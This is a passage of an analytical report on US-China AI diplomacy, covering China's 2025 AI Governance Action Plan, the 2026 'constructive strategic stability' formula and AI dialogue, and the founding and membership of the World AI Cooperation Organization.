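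In point 12, the plan calls on "leading countries in AI" to help developing ones through joint laboratories, training, shared data and "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. Such an arrangement between the United States and China would be a real guardrail, because each would have to trust the other's examination of a dangerous model. But the plan lists mutual recognition as a way to help poorer countries and does not propose it between the United States and China. Point 13 encourages companies and research institutes from different countries to keep talking about technology and safety.

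### Criticism without a name

The Action Plan does not mention the United States or any other country, as Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* notes, but Point 2 urges countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". A reader in Washington would think first of export controls, while one in Nairobi could as easily think of high prices, patents or a shortage of data centers. Kenya's government could therefore support the clause without taking sides in the dispute over chip exports.

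The plan's opening paragraph calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can withhold, such as the light from a lighthouse. Advanced AI does not fit this definition well, since chips are scarce and a company can refuse to sell access to a model. The phrase makes more sense as a claim about how governments should behave. If AI belongs to everyone, a country is wrong to treat its lead as a national asset and restrict what others can buy.

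The claim that AI is a public good is stronger in English than in Chinese. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translated the Chinese as saying that AI "can also serve as" one. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, used the stronger version, telling reporters that AI "is a global public good", according to *Toward a Shared Future*, from Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC.

All of this is softer than the 2023 Initiative, which objected to monopolies and coercive measures. Chinese officials had not dropped the complaint, however. Concordia AI reports that Science Minister Yin Hejun called technological monopolies a major challenge at a meeting of ministers during the same conference. The drafters may have wanted a text that more governments could support, as with the UN resolution. They may also have seen little reason to provoke Washington, which had recently let Nvidia resume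 sales of the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market.

### What the plan leaves out

The Global AI Governance Action Plan does not use the words "competition," "guardrails" or "win-win" in any of its 13 points. It reads as if there were no U.S.-China rivalry and therefore no need for rules to contain one.

The plan sets no limit on computing power or on how capable an AI system may be, and in point 4 it calls on countries to build computing power faster. It provides no way for one government to verify that another is keeping its word. The only future date in the plan is 2030, the target year for the UN's existing development goals. Most sentences begin with "we need to", "we encourage" or "we support", and none creates a binding duty.

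The plan also does not mention military AI, although the 2023 Initiative had a sentence on it and Xi had agreed at Lima to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. It never uses the phrase "human control", only the vaguer "controllability".

The plan's lack of binding duties is unsurprising, because a conference cannot bind governments. The missing reference to human control was probably a drafting accident, since Li Qiang said in his opening speech that humanity should always control AI. The omission of military AI looks more deliberate. China had sponsored a UN resolution that excluded the subject, and a year later it was still missing from the Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, as published by Jiemian. Beijing made its one specific promise on military AI to an American president and has kept the subject out of the texts it writes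 for developing countries.

### The American plan of the same week

Three days before the Shanghai conference opened, the Trump administration released its own plan, *America's AI Action Plan*. It begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its three parts cover faster innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

| | American plan, July 23 | Chinese plan, July 26 |
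|---|---|---|
| Aim | National dominance in AI | AI as an international public good |
| Main audience | US agencies and industry | Governments, above all in developing countries |
| Chips | Stricter export controls | Fewer "technology barriers" |
| Other countries | Buyers of American AI, if they join an alliance | Partners in training, infrastructure and joint laboratories |
| International bodies | Places to counter Chinese influence | The UN as "main channel" |
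| Dangers named | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons | Misuse, bias, poor data security |

Most of the American plan consists of tasks for named federal agencies. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the text, the Commerce Department should write new export controls on components of chip-making equipment and explore whether location features in advanced chips could show that the chips are not in "countries of concern". Allies should follow American controls and not sell China what American companies cannot, and the plan mentions secondary tariffs as a way to get them to comply. Chinese drafters could have cited several of these measures as examples of technology barriers.

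The American plan uses the word "guardrails" for security rules that keep adversaries, including China, from inserting "sensitive inputs" into American data centers. Biden had used it for limits that both the United States and China would accept.

America's AI Action Plan was more specific than the Chinese plan about the risks of AI. It called for government testers to evaluate how the most powerful models might help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also argued that the risks in American models are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon possess. The plan recommends working with American developers and allies, though this reasoning is also a fair argument for sharing information with Beijing.

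Both governments favor open-source models, better data, research into interpretability and more electricity for data centers. Mark Scott of the Atlantic Council thinks such shared interests might lead to common technical standards or to shared datasets in fields like public health. But each country can pursue nearly all of these interests alone, so they give neither much reason to bargain. Just Security found no credible mechanism in either document for bridging the two countries' differences.

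Graham Brookie, also of the Atlantic Council, says the closeness of the two dates is "no coincidence". But the Shanghai conference takes place every year, and most of the 13 points restate positions from 2023 and 2024. The American release made the Chinese text look more generous, whether or not anyone in Beijing planned it.

### A working agenda or a diplomatic appeal

In *A new paradigm*, a China Daily commentary, Liu (2025) presents the Action Plan as a governance framework with 13 concrete measures. Point 10 partly supports this reading, because governments could set up the joint testing and emergency procedures it includes. Concordia AI calls the safety proposals detailed, but found no public indication of which government bodies would carry them out, or how.

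Concordia AI points out that the plan was issued in the conference's name and not directly by the central government, which ranks it below an initiative in Xi's own name. However, Li Qiang presented it and the foreign ministry published it, so its content is official policy. Issuing it in the conference's name allowed Liu to describe it as a joint effort by China and "global partners".

Other analysts read the plan mainly as a bid for developing countries' support. Puyosa calls its emphasis on shared benefits and sustainable development a "strategic play" and thinks those countries could find the American plan confrontational. Thibaut describes how the diplomacy helps Chinese business. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, for example, offers governments complete AI packages, often with financing and training that also promote Chinese ways of governing technology. Tech Policy Press'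 *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* describes Washington's attitude toward international bodies under Trump as possibly hostile. That left China with less opposition where it was seeking support.

Brookie goes further, arguing that China ultimately wants to replace the present international order with one centered on state control. The 13 points are weak evidence for that, since they mention national sovereignty but also invite companies, researchers and social organizations to take part. His case has to rest on China's conduct elsewhere. Puyosa notes that digital rights groups in Africa and Latin America often criticize data rules modeled on China's because they fear surveillance.

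The plan can be both a governance agenda and an appeal for diplomatic support, since a training course can teach an official something useful and also win China a vote at the UN. Events over the following year give a better idea of which parts of the plan were workable.

### What had happened by late 2026

The clearest progress was at the UN. The General Assembly set up the scientific panel with 40 experts, and the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the UN convened all 193 member states and that the panel's first report informed the session. Point 11 of the Action Plan had called for this, but China can take only part of the credit because both bodies were already UN proposals when the plan endorsed them.

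The fullest account of the rest comes from China. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) reviews the plan's first year for a research center at Fudan University in Shanghai. The center has a stake in how the plan is judged, since both were launched at the same opening ceremony, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). Yao's list of achievements since the plan's release includes the UN resolution of July 2024, which came a year earlier.

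Open-source AI has the most impressive figures. By February 2026, Yao reports, Alibaba had released more than 400 Qwen models, and developers had downloaded them over a billion times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Singapore's national AI program switched from a model by the American company Meta to Qwen for its Southeast Asian language model, and a team in Uganda used Qwen to build a model that covers 31 Ugandan languages. Points 4 and 5 describe this kind of access. But Chinese companies were publishing strong open models before July 2025 and had commercial reasons to continue, so the plan probably contributed little.

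Capacity building began with a workshop in Shanghai in October 2025 that trained 38 people from 21 countries. In July 2026 Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or about 1,000 a year, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also promised AI application centers with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that relies on AI. Yao had counted full deployments of MAZU in seven countries by April 2026. Unlike anything in the Action Plan, these promises have numbers and a time frame, so other governments will be able to check them.

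The Chinese government also answered part of Concordia AI's objection that nobody was in charge. On July 17, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, issued a follow-up plan with other departments. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists eight initiatives, on subjects including data, computing power, open source and safety. Most of them repeat themes from 2025, but a powerful ministry now backs them. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the document "unmistakably" a to-do list for the World AI Cooperation Organization. Li Qiang had proposed the organization the day the original plan was released, and it was established the same day as the follow-up plan.

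Safety cooperation lagged behind. Ministers from China and ASEAN agreed to promote a joint AI Safety Network covering safety assessment, early warning, deepfake detection and emergency response. Yao describes that agreement but no working network. Mutual recognition of safety tests had advanced even less. In a United Nations transcript of the Global Dialogue, a co-chair lists "pathways towards mutual recognition" among the things to build before the 2027 session. The Chair's Statement from Shanghai that July only urges countries to recognize each other's standards.

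The same statement brought back some of the missing terms. It calls on leading companies to equip their models with "necessary guardrails" and prepare for threats to power grids, banks and transport, and it says AI must always remain under human control. It also supports "fair participation in global competition" by companies from every country. Chinese officials could by then use both American terms in their own document, but they applied "guardrails" to AI models and "competition" to companies, not to relations between the two governments.

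## May 2026: Beijing adopts its own version of limited competition

Two months before the Shanghai statement, Xi had already included "competition" in a set formulation about China-U.S. relations. Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. On May 14 the two leaders agreed to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In the Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Xi says the phrase will guide relations for "the next three years and beyond", slightly longer than Trump has left in office.

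In arms control, "strategic stability" usually means that neither of two nuclear powers has a reason to strike first. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that Beijing's version is as much about politics and economics as about the military balance. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, set out the concept in a paper on the day Trump arrived. According to Shi Jiangtao of the South China Morning Post, the paper presented it as a way for the two countries to coexist in a strategic stalemate. Washington had some part in the wording too, since it had adopted the term "strategic stability" in February, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026).

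### The four layers

Xi defined the phrase as four kinds of stability, and Wang Yi explained each a day later in *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *Chinese, U.S. presidents agree on new vision for bilateral ties* (China Daily, 2026), a state press report, gives an early English version of the definition that differs from the ministry's on two of the four.

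| Ministry's English | Early state press English | Wang Yi's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive stability, with cooperation as the mainstay | The same | Neither economy can cut the other out or prosper without it |
| Healthy stability, with competition within proper limits | Sound stability, with moderate competition | Competition must be fair, follow rules and not become zero-sum |
| Constant stability, with manageable differences | The same | Policy should be steady, and both sides should keep their word |
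| Lasting stability, with expectable peace | Enduring stability, with promises of peace | War would have consequences "no one can bear" |

The Chinese phrase for the competition layer, *jingzheng youdu*, means roughly that competition has a measure. Translating it as "moderate competition" suggests that both countries should compete less hard. The ministry's wording, "within proper limits," would let them compete as hard as they like inside a boundary, which is closer to the American idea of guardrails.

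"Promises of peace" is more misleading, because it sounds like a pledge not to use force. The Chinese phrase means only that peace can be expected, and Xi attached a warning about Taiwan to it. A "Zhong Sheng" article in the *People's Daily* discusses only Taiwan under this heading. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily translated the article in *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*.

Until May 2026, mostly spokespeople conceded that the two countries compete, while Xi dismissed major-country competition as out of step with the times. That month Xi himself included competition in his definition of the relationship, though Wang Yi still said that relations "should not be defined by competition", as Wang Wenbin had in 2021. Later in May, Gao Fei, who heads the China Foreign Affairs University, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the two countries should "manage the boundaries of competition". *Gao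 Fei on Building a China-US Relationship of Constructive Strategic Stability* (2026), the newsletter's translation of his article, remarks on the turnaround since 2022 and 2023, when it was the Biden administration that talked about guardrails.

Wang Yi also gave the formula a "bottom line". Both countries must abide by the three joint communiqués, which date from 1972 to 1982 and deal largely with Taiwan. They must also respect each other's social systems and development paths, core interests and major concerns, and right to development. Most of this repeats the red lines that Xi had called "the most important guardrails" in Lima, but Xi was telling the United States what it must not challenge, while Wang described duties for both countries.

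In practice the duties fall mostly on Washington, which sells arms to Taiwan and restricts chip sales to China. But an American negotiator could use the same words against Beijing. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* describes strong evidence that Chinese state hackers have positioned themselves inside American energy, water and communications networks. If "major concerns" applies equally to both countries, the phrase should cover those intrusions.

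### Beijing's limits and American guardrails

Both governments now admit that they compete, but they disagree about how much competition should define the relationship. The Biden administration started from competition and used guardrails to keep it safe, while Xi put cooperation first. Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Caixin Global (2026) that the new phrase counters the American "strategic competition" label, which in his view crowds out cooperation. The "Zhong Sheng" article in the *People's Daily* calls competition unavoidable and says that it should resemble track and field rather than boxing. In Wilder's account, Xi had earlier disliked the word "competition" because of the kind of race that the newspaper now presented as healthy.

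Xi and Wang Yi did not say who decides which limits are "proper", whereas guardrails need both sides' agreement. Clarke (2026), an Australian specialist on China, reads Wang's bottom line as a clear indication of Beijing's limits. Wang gave that bottom line under the heading of peace, so Clarke is inferring the link to competition. The "Zhong Sheng" article supports the inference by rejecting "artificially imposed restrictions" and any attempt to gain an advantage by tying another country's hands and feet. Most Chinese readers would take that as a description of American export controls.

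Washington did not want to share the drafting either. During the summit, Bessent said the United States would use "US best practices, US values" to set the course on AI and then "roll those out to the world", according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. In an essay written the same week, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favored shared guardrails but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone. AI Safety in China's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue* quotes the essay in its collection of Chinese experts' views on the summit.

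Beijing's formula also differs from American guardrails for AI in that it applies to broad areas of policy rather than particular dangers. In the state-run magazine Beijing Review, Wang Peng and Long Yushuai list political security, Taiwan, military communication, economic and technological relations, exchanges between the two peoples and global issues (*Strategic stability needs a shared meaning* (2026)). Xi asked for better use of diplomatic and military channels, including the kind Beijing had closed in 2022, but neither he nor Wang Yi proposed a hotline or a ban on any use of a technology.

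Whether a government has breached Beijing's formula is a matter of interpretation, whereas it is fairly clear when a government breaks a ban, even if nobody can prove it. Nye (2026), in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, calls the phrase a device for assigning blame and argues that the ambiguity is deliberate, because it lets Beijing describe any future tariff, export control or arms sale to Taiwan as Washington breaking the stability that Trump accepted.

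Nye's argument fits the text well, but Beijing would have trouble applying such a standard consistently. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. Washington then cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to *Trump and Xi already talked AI guardrails once this year* (Stan, 2026). In September 2026, Chinese customs was still blocking the chips. Beijing may have good reasons for this, such as protecting the market for its own chipmakers, but the block is also an artificial restriction on trade in technology.

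### What the summit produced on AI

The Chinese readout and Wang Yi's briefing do not mention AI, and neither does the American fact sheet of May 17, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (White House, 2026). Any account of what the leaders agreed on AI must therefore rely on officials' remarks, which do not match.

Bessent ranked the planned talks on a protocol for the strongest models among the meeting's three most important achievements and expected the talks to start in four to eight weeks. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" and had "talked about possibly working together" on them, but he did not explain what he meant by standard guardrails. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that the two sides signed nothing.

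Beijing confirmed the talks on May 19, when a reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV asked about them. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the presidents had held "constructive exchanges on AI" and agreed to start a dialogue between the governments, according to the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). He gave no date or agenda and did not mention Bessent's protocol. He said the two countries, as "leading AI powers", should both promote AI's development and improve its governance. The two readouts of April 2024 had differed in the same way.

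The officials' accounts also conflict on chips. Trump said he discussed the H200 with Xi, while Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that export controls had not come up. Both could be true if the presidents discussed sales of that one chip but not the controls themselves. The summit created a Board of Trade to manage commerce between the two governments, but only in "non-sensitive goods". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations takes this to mean that advanced chips and AI stay "outside the room".

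Brookings (2026) nevertheless calls the AI talks a significant outcome that got too little attention. That is partly fair, but the May 2026 agreement to talk set no date and was about as valuable as the undated agreement of August 2024, which led to nothing.

Chinese scholars had more specific ideas. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping framework for cooperation was unrealistic and proposed narrower steps, such as exchanges on how to test models, joint exercises and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. She warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the Lima promise on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so he also wanted China and the United States to agree on which uses to rule out. None of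 these proposals was official policy, but Xiao's incident channel closely resembles what the two presidents agreed to in September.

### Competition in AI

On June 5, three weeks after the summit, another CCTV reporter asked Mao Ning about Western commentary that the AI race had become a contest between China and the United States. According to the ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026), Mao replied that AI should not belong to major countries, "still less dominated by contest and rivalry". Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) translates the last part to say that AI should not "slide into an arena of confrontation". Xinhua's version leaves more room for competition, since two companies can compete without confrontation.

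Mao said rivalry should not dominate AI, much as Wang Yi had said competition should not define relations, and neither ruled competition out. Her wording therefore does not quite support the conclusion that Beijing accepts competition in the relationship as a whole but rejects it in AI. Wang's explanation of "proper limits" did not exempt any technology. Six weeks after Mao spoke, the Shanghai conference statement supported fair competition among AI companies.

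A better explanation is that Chinese officials adjust their language to the audience. Before the summit Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, said in an interview that the two countries should run a "race to the top" on AI safety. Guo, asked about the summit, described China and the United States as the two leading AI powers. Mao, asked about the AI race, said AI should not belong to major countries, then promoted the coming Shanghai conference and the World AI Cooperation Organization. The conference and the organization were aimed largely at developing countries, whose governments would not want to hear that AI was a matter for two powers.

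Chinese writers addressing domestic readers were franker about rivalry. Tracking People's Daily found that competition remained the underlying theme of Chinese commentary on the summit. The scholar Wu Xinbo wrote that the new arrangement "wins time and space for our development". But Gao Fei, also writing for Chinese readers, listed AI with climate change and public health as a challenge for the two countries to face together.

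Audience cannot be the whole explanation, because Guo and Mao answered the same broadcaster at the same kind of press conference, and foreign diplomats read both transcripts. But the broadcaster asked them different questions. Mao had to respond to the idea of a national AI race, and accepting that idea would have weakened China's case against export controls. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) presents her answer as a reply to Western "hype" and adds an economist's examples of Chinese and American companies working together on models and robots.

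Another argument for rejecting the race is about safety. In the week of the summit, Xiao wrote that the idea of an AI race increases mistrust and gives developers the wrong incentives on safety. Americans who favor guardrails could agree with all of this, but the argument is convenient for the country that is behind. It would be more persuasive if Beijing also offered to slow its own companies down, and neither Guo nor Mao made that offer.

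An American official can now quote Xi to show that competition is legitimate, but cannot use the formula to get Beijing to accept chip controls as an ordinary part of it, because Beijing considers those controls outside the proper limits of competition.

### The dispute over meaning

The White House fact sheet includes the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability" but adds "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", which is not in the Chinese readout. The fact sheet omits the four layers, the bottom line and Taiwan. Most of it concerns trade, including 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm goods. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also used Beijing's phrase on May 30 at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore.

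Clarke thinks Beijing will regard this as a victory. In his account, Chinese leaders showed little interest in guardrails under Biden because they believed that the United States was declining and that time was on their side. They still believe it is declining but now worry that this makes it more likely to use force, so they want managed competition within limits they have defined. He adds that the Trump administration has apparently accepted the phrase but perhaps not its substance. An American fact sheet without the bottom line commits Washington to very little.

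Liu also thinks Beijing wanted to change the vocabulary of the relationship, but she gives more weight to what each side gained from keeping the terms vague. This let Trump advertise deals before the midterm elections and Xi advertise a doctrine. She calls the result "managed rivalry through bilateral bargaining", which could prove less stable than Biden's competition with guardrails. The governments have set up a forum to bargain over trade but have not settled what either may do in the fields where they compete hardest.

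Nye considers the formula a downgrade. He compares it with earlier Chinese labels for the relationship, from the "constructive strategic partnership" of 1997 to the "new type of major-country relations" that Xi proposed in 2013, and concludes that Beijing has moved from seeking a partnership to managing a rivalry. He adds that Beijing tends to use "constructive" and "stable" for troubled relationships. Xi applied both words to Japan in October 2025, a week before the two countries began a dispute over Taiwan. Nye goes too far, however, when he writes that the formula rests on stability alone. Cooperation is the first of its four layers, and Gao still described the 2013 label as the eventual goal.

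*Between Beijing and Washington, how long can 'constructive strategic stability' last?* (Yu, 2026) describes a "tentative truce" in a relationship that remains fundamentally competitive. Yu expects domestic needs to decide how long it lasts. Trump has to deal with the cost of living and with military commitments in the Middle East, while China wants time to become self-reliant in technology. CSDS (2026), a research center in Brussels, also expects the new stability to be fragile. If Yu is right about China's purpose, Beijing has a reason to avoid a crisis now, but that reason will weaken as Chinese companies need fewer American chips.

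Chinese scholars are more hopeful. Da (2026) points out in *The Emerging U.S.-China Détente* that leaders in both countries had not broadly agreed on how to define the relationship for more than a decade. A scholar quoted by Peking University's IGCU says that the formula "sets clear guardrails for managing frictions", using the American word with approval.

Wang Peng and Long Yushuai, in the Beijing Review article, ask for a shared meaning because they think the two governments lack one. They object to the White House's additions. American officials have long used "fairness", they write, to complain about Chinese subsidies and state companies, and "reciprocity" in Trump's trade vocabulary often means retaliation. They argue that Washington should not revise the phrase's meaning unilaterally. But their shared meaning would be largely the Chinese one, which they concede would require American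 restraint on Taiwan, technology and alliances, contrary to current American policy.

The governments at least settled the wording during Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to build a constructive relationship of strategic stability* (2026) reports that the relationship would be "based on respect, fairness and reciprocity". Beijing thus accepted "fairness" and "reciprocity", the two words Beijing Review had criticized in July, with "respect" placed first. Xinhua's one-line announcement included no common list of limits.

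A week later Xinhua published a column by Lyazid Benhami, *Strategic stability, a new framework for China-U.S. relations* (2026), whose language is close to that of the Biden White House. Benhami writes that the aim is less to eliminate competition than to keep it from becoming uncontrollable, and that some differences "must be managed". A signed column carries little authority, and Chinese officials have not gone that far. Benhami also cautions that a diplomatic phrase rarely changes a relationship unless decisions and working channels follow it.

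## July 2026: the World AI Cooperation Organization is founded

Between Trump's visit to Beijing in May and Xi's visit to Washington in September, China founded an international organization for AI without the United States. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). By November, Beijing counted 38 founding members and had become the first to ratify the agreement. It was still setting up the organization.

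### From proposal to signature

Li Qiang proposed the organization in a speech to the Shanghai conference on July 26, 2025. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presented it as part of an effort to make the development and governance of AI more open, inclusive and equitable. Xi promoted the idea in Gyeongju, South Korea, on November 1, 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). He was speaking to the leaders of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. APEC members China, Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brunei and Vietnam have signed, but the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, which also belong to APEC, were not among the founders.

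In June 2026, at a press conference on a government white paper about global governance, Chinese officials announced that preparations for the organization were speeding up. CGTN (2026) described the organization as a response to the Global South, which wanted help closing the "digital and intelligent divide". Stan (2026) notes in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that no government had formally announced before the signing ceremony that it would join.

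Wang Yi signed the agreement for China. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from its presidential office, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended as a guest.

The next day Xi opened the Shanghai conference in person for the first time and announced that WAICO had been established. He called it "an important milestone in the history of AI development", and Xinhua headlined its report *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Whether WAICO was the first depends on the definition. Governments were already working together in the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now hosts, but that partnership is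 not based on a treaty of its own.

### What Beijing has disclosed about the agreement

China's official accounts summarize the agreement without reproducing it. The foreign ministry describes WAICO as an independent, Shanghai-based intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The fullest account, Xinhua's Chinese-language report of July 19, lists the subjects the agreement covers, including the organization's functions, structure, decision-making procedure and membership, but gives almost none of the rules.

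| Subject | What the official accounts include | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Organs | A structure exists | The bodies, and who appoints their heads |
| Voting | A decision-making procedure exists; members are equal sovereigns | Whether members vote, and whether votes are equal |
| Funding | Nothing | The budget, members' dues and China's share |
| Entry into force | China has ratified | How many ratifications are needed |
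| Safety and standards | Dialogue, shared policy views and best practices | Any power to test, inspect or set binding rules |
| Membership | More countries are welcome | The terms for joining, leaving or observing |

How far China controls the organization would depend mainly on the voting rule. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded, votes are based mainly on how much capital each country has put in. China holds about a quarter of them, enough to block major decisions. Xinhua's reference to "sovereign equality" suggests that WAICO will give each member one vote or decide by consensus, but the phrase may just be standard diplomatic language. Even with equal votes, a host that paid most of the bills would have a large say in what the staff worked on.

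The accounts also conflict on whether WAICO exists yet. Xi announced its establishment on July 17. Two days later, Xinhua called the signing an important interim step and described the agreement as a legal basis for the organization's "formal establishment", which evidently had not happened yet. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement on November 6. Its one-sentence decision contains none of the agreement's terms.

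On November 9, Guo Jiakun told reporters that China would keep pushing to get the organization running, and he invited more countries to join. In Xinhua's report of the press conference, he named no head of the organization, gave no date for a first meeting and referred to its "preparatory process". *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, praised China for ratifying in less than four months because AI governance could not wait. That is quick for a treaty, but China proposed the organization and will host it, so it has more reason to hurry than anyone else. How soon the other 37 ratify will be better evidence of their commitment.

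### Three priorities

Xinhua lists three areas of work for WAICO. The first is capacity building through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. In the second, WAICO is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage members to use AI in their industries and build open-source models together. The third is supporting the UN and helping carry out the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

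The word "safe" appears among WAICO's purposes, but safety is not one of its three priorities. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* also lists standards and safety frameworks among the subjects on which WAICO will encourage countries to work together. If WAICO's training courses teach officials from 38 countries to evaluate models in a particular way, many of them may adopt that method at home. But the official accounts describe no power to require a company to test a model or a government to report an accident.

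Xinhua also assures prospective members that joining will not affect their cooperation with third parties or bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on their own AI development. The first assurance is useful to a government that buys American chips and worries about having to choose between the United States and China. It contrasts with the American plan of July 2025, which offered American AI to countries that joined an alliance. But Beijing cannot guarantee that Washington will also see membership as compatible with cooperation.

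The promise about constraints is harder to reconcile with safety. Any serious rule on dangerous models constrains somebody's development, so whether a rule is acceptable would depend on what counts as "unnecessary". Beijing has not defined that word, nor the "proper limits" it sets for competition.

The organization may also be limited to civilian uses. Vision IAS's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) Launched* (2026) describes its field as AI "in the civilian domain". Vision IAS, which prepares candidates for India's civil service exams, is a weak source for a treaty, and neither the foreign ministry's summary nor Xinhua's includes the restriction. The restriction is still plausible because Beijing has kept military AI out of its other recent texts for developing countries.

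### Who joined and who stayed out

The fullest list of the 29 original signatories is in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Vajiram & Ravi, another Indian exam-preparation company. The list includes 12 Asian and 10 African countries, which matches the count in Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Five more governments signed by the end of July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

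| Region | Signed on July 16 | Signed by July 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Togo |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | |
| Latin America | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | |

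Another four countries make up the 38 that Guo counted in November.

The list does not include the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Israel, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. China is therefore the only country in the table that builds much leading-edge AI. The Trump administration was unlikely to join an organization in Shanghai with Russia and Iran as members, because its July 2025 plan treated international bodies as places to counter Chinese influence.

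Several large developing countries, including India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Bangladesh, are also missing from the table. India's absence attracted the most comment. Of the five countries that gave BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, its name, only India did not sign. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, calls this a peculiar position for a government that was due to chair the BRICS summit that September.

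Before Prime Minister Narendra Modi traveled to China for a regional summit in 2025, Indian officials told reporters that India might endorse wider cooperation on AI in the summit's declaration, including the new organization, but would not commit to joining. Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body* quotes one official who called the response "calibrated" and said India has always wanted more global cooperation on AI. That helps explain the polite tone, but it doesn't fully explain why India stayed out. India is also China's rival in Asia and wants to speak for developing countries itself, which would be harder if it joined a Chinese organization in Shanghai.

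Far more governments have supported Beijing's language on AI than the 38 that have joined its organization. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's UN resolution in 2024, and official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended the July 2026 conference, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Sponsoring a UN resolution commits a government to nothing, while joining a treaty can bring dues and obligations and may annoy Washington. Some governments may be waiting to learn what membership will require, and 38 is a respectable number for an organization that has yet to start work.

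### What China pledged alongside it

Xi pledged 5,000 training places, AI application centers and weather-warning technology in his speech on July 17. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names the six groupings that will get the centers: ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic bloc in Eurasia. Xi also said China would improve its laws, technical standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe and controllable.

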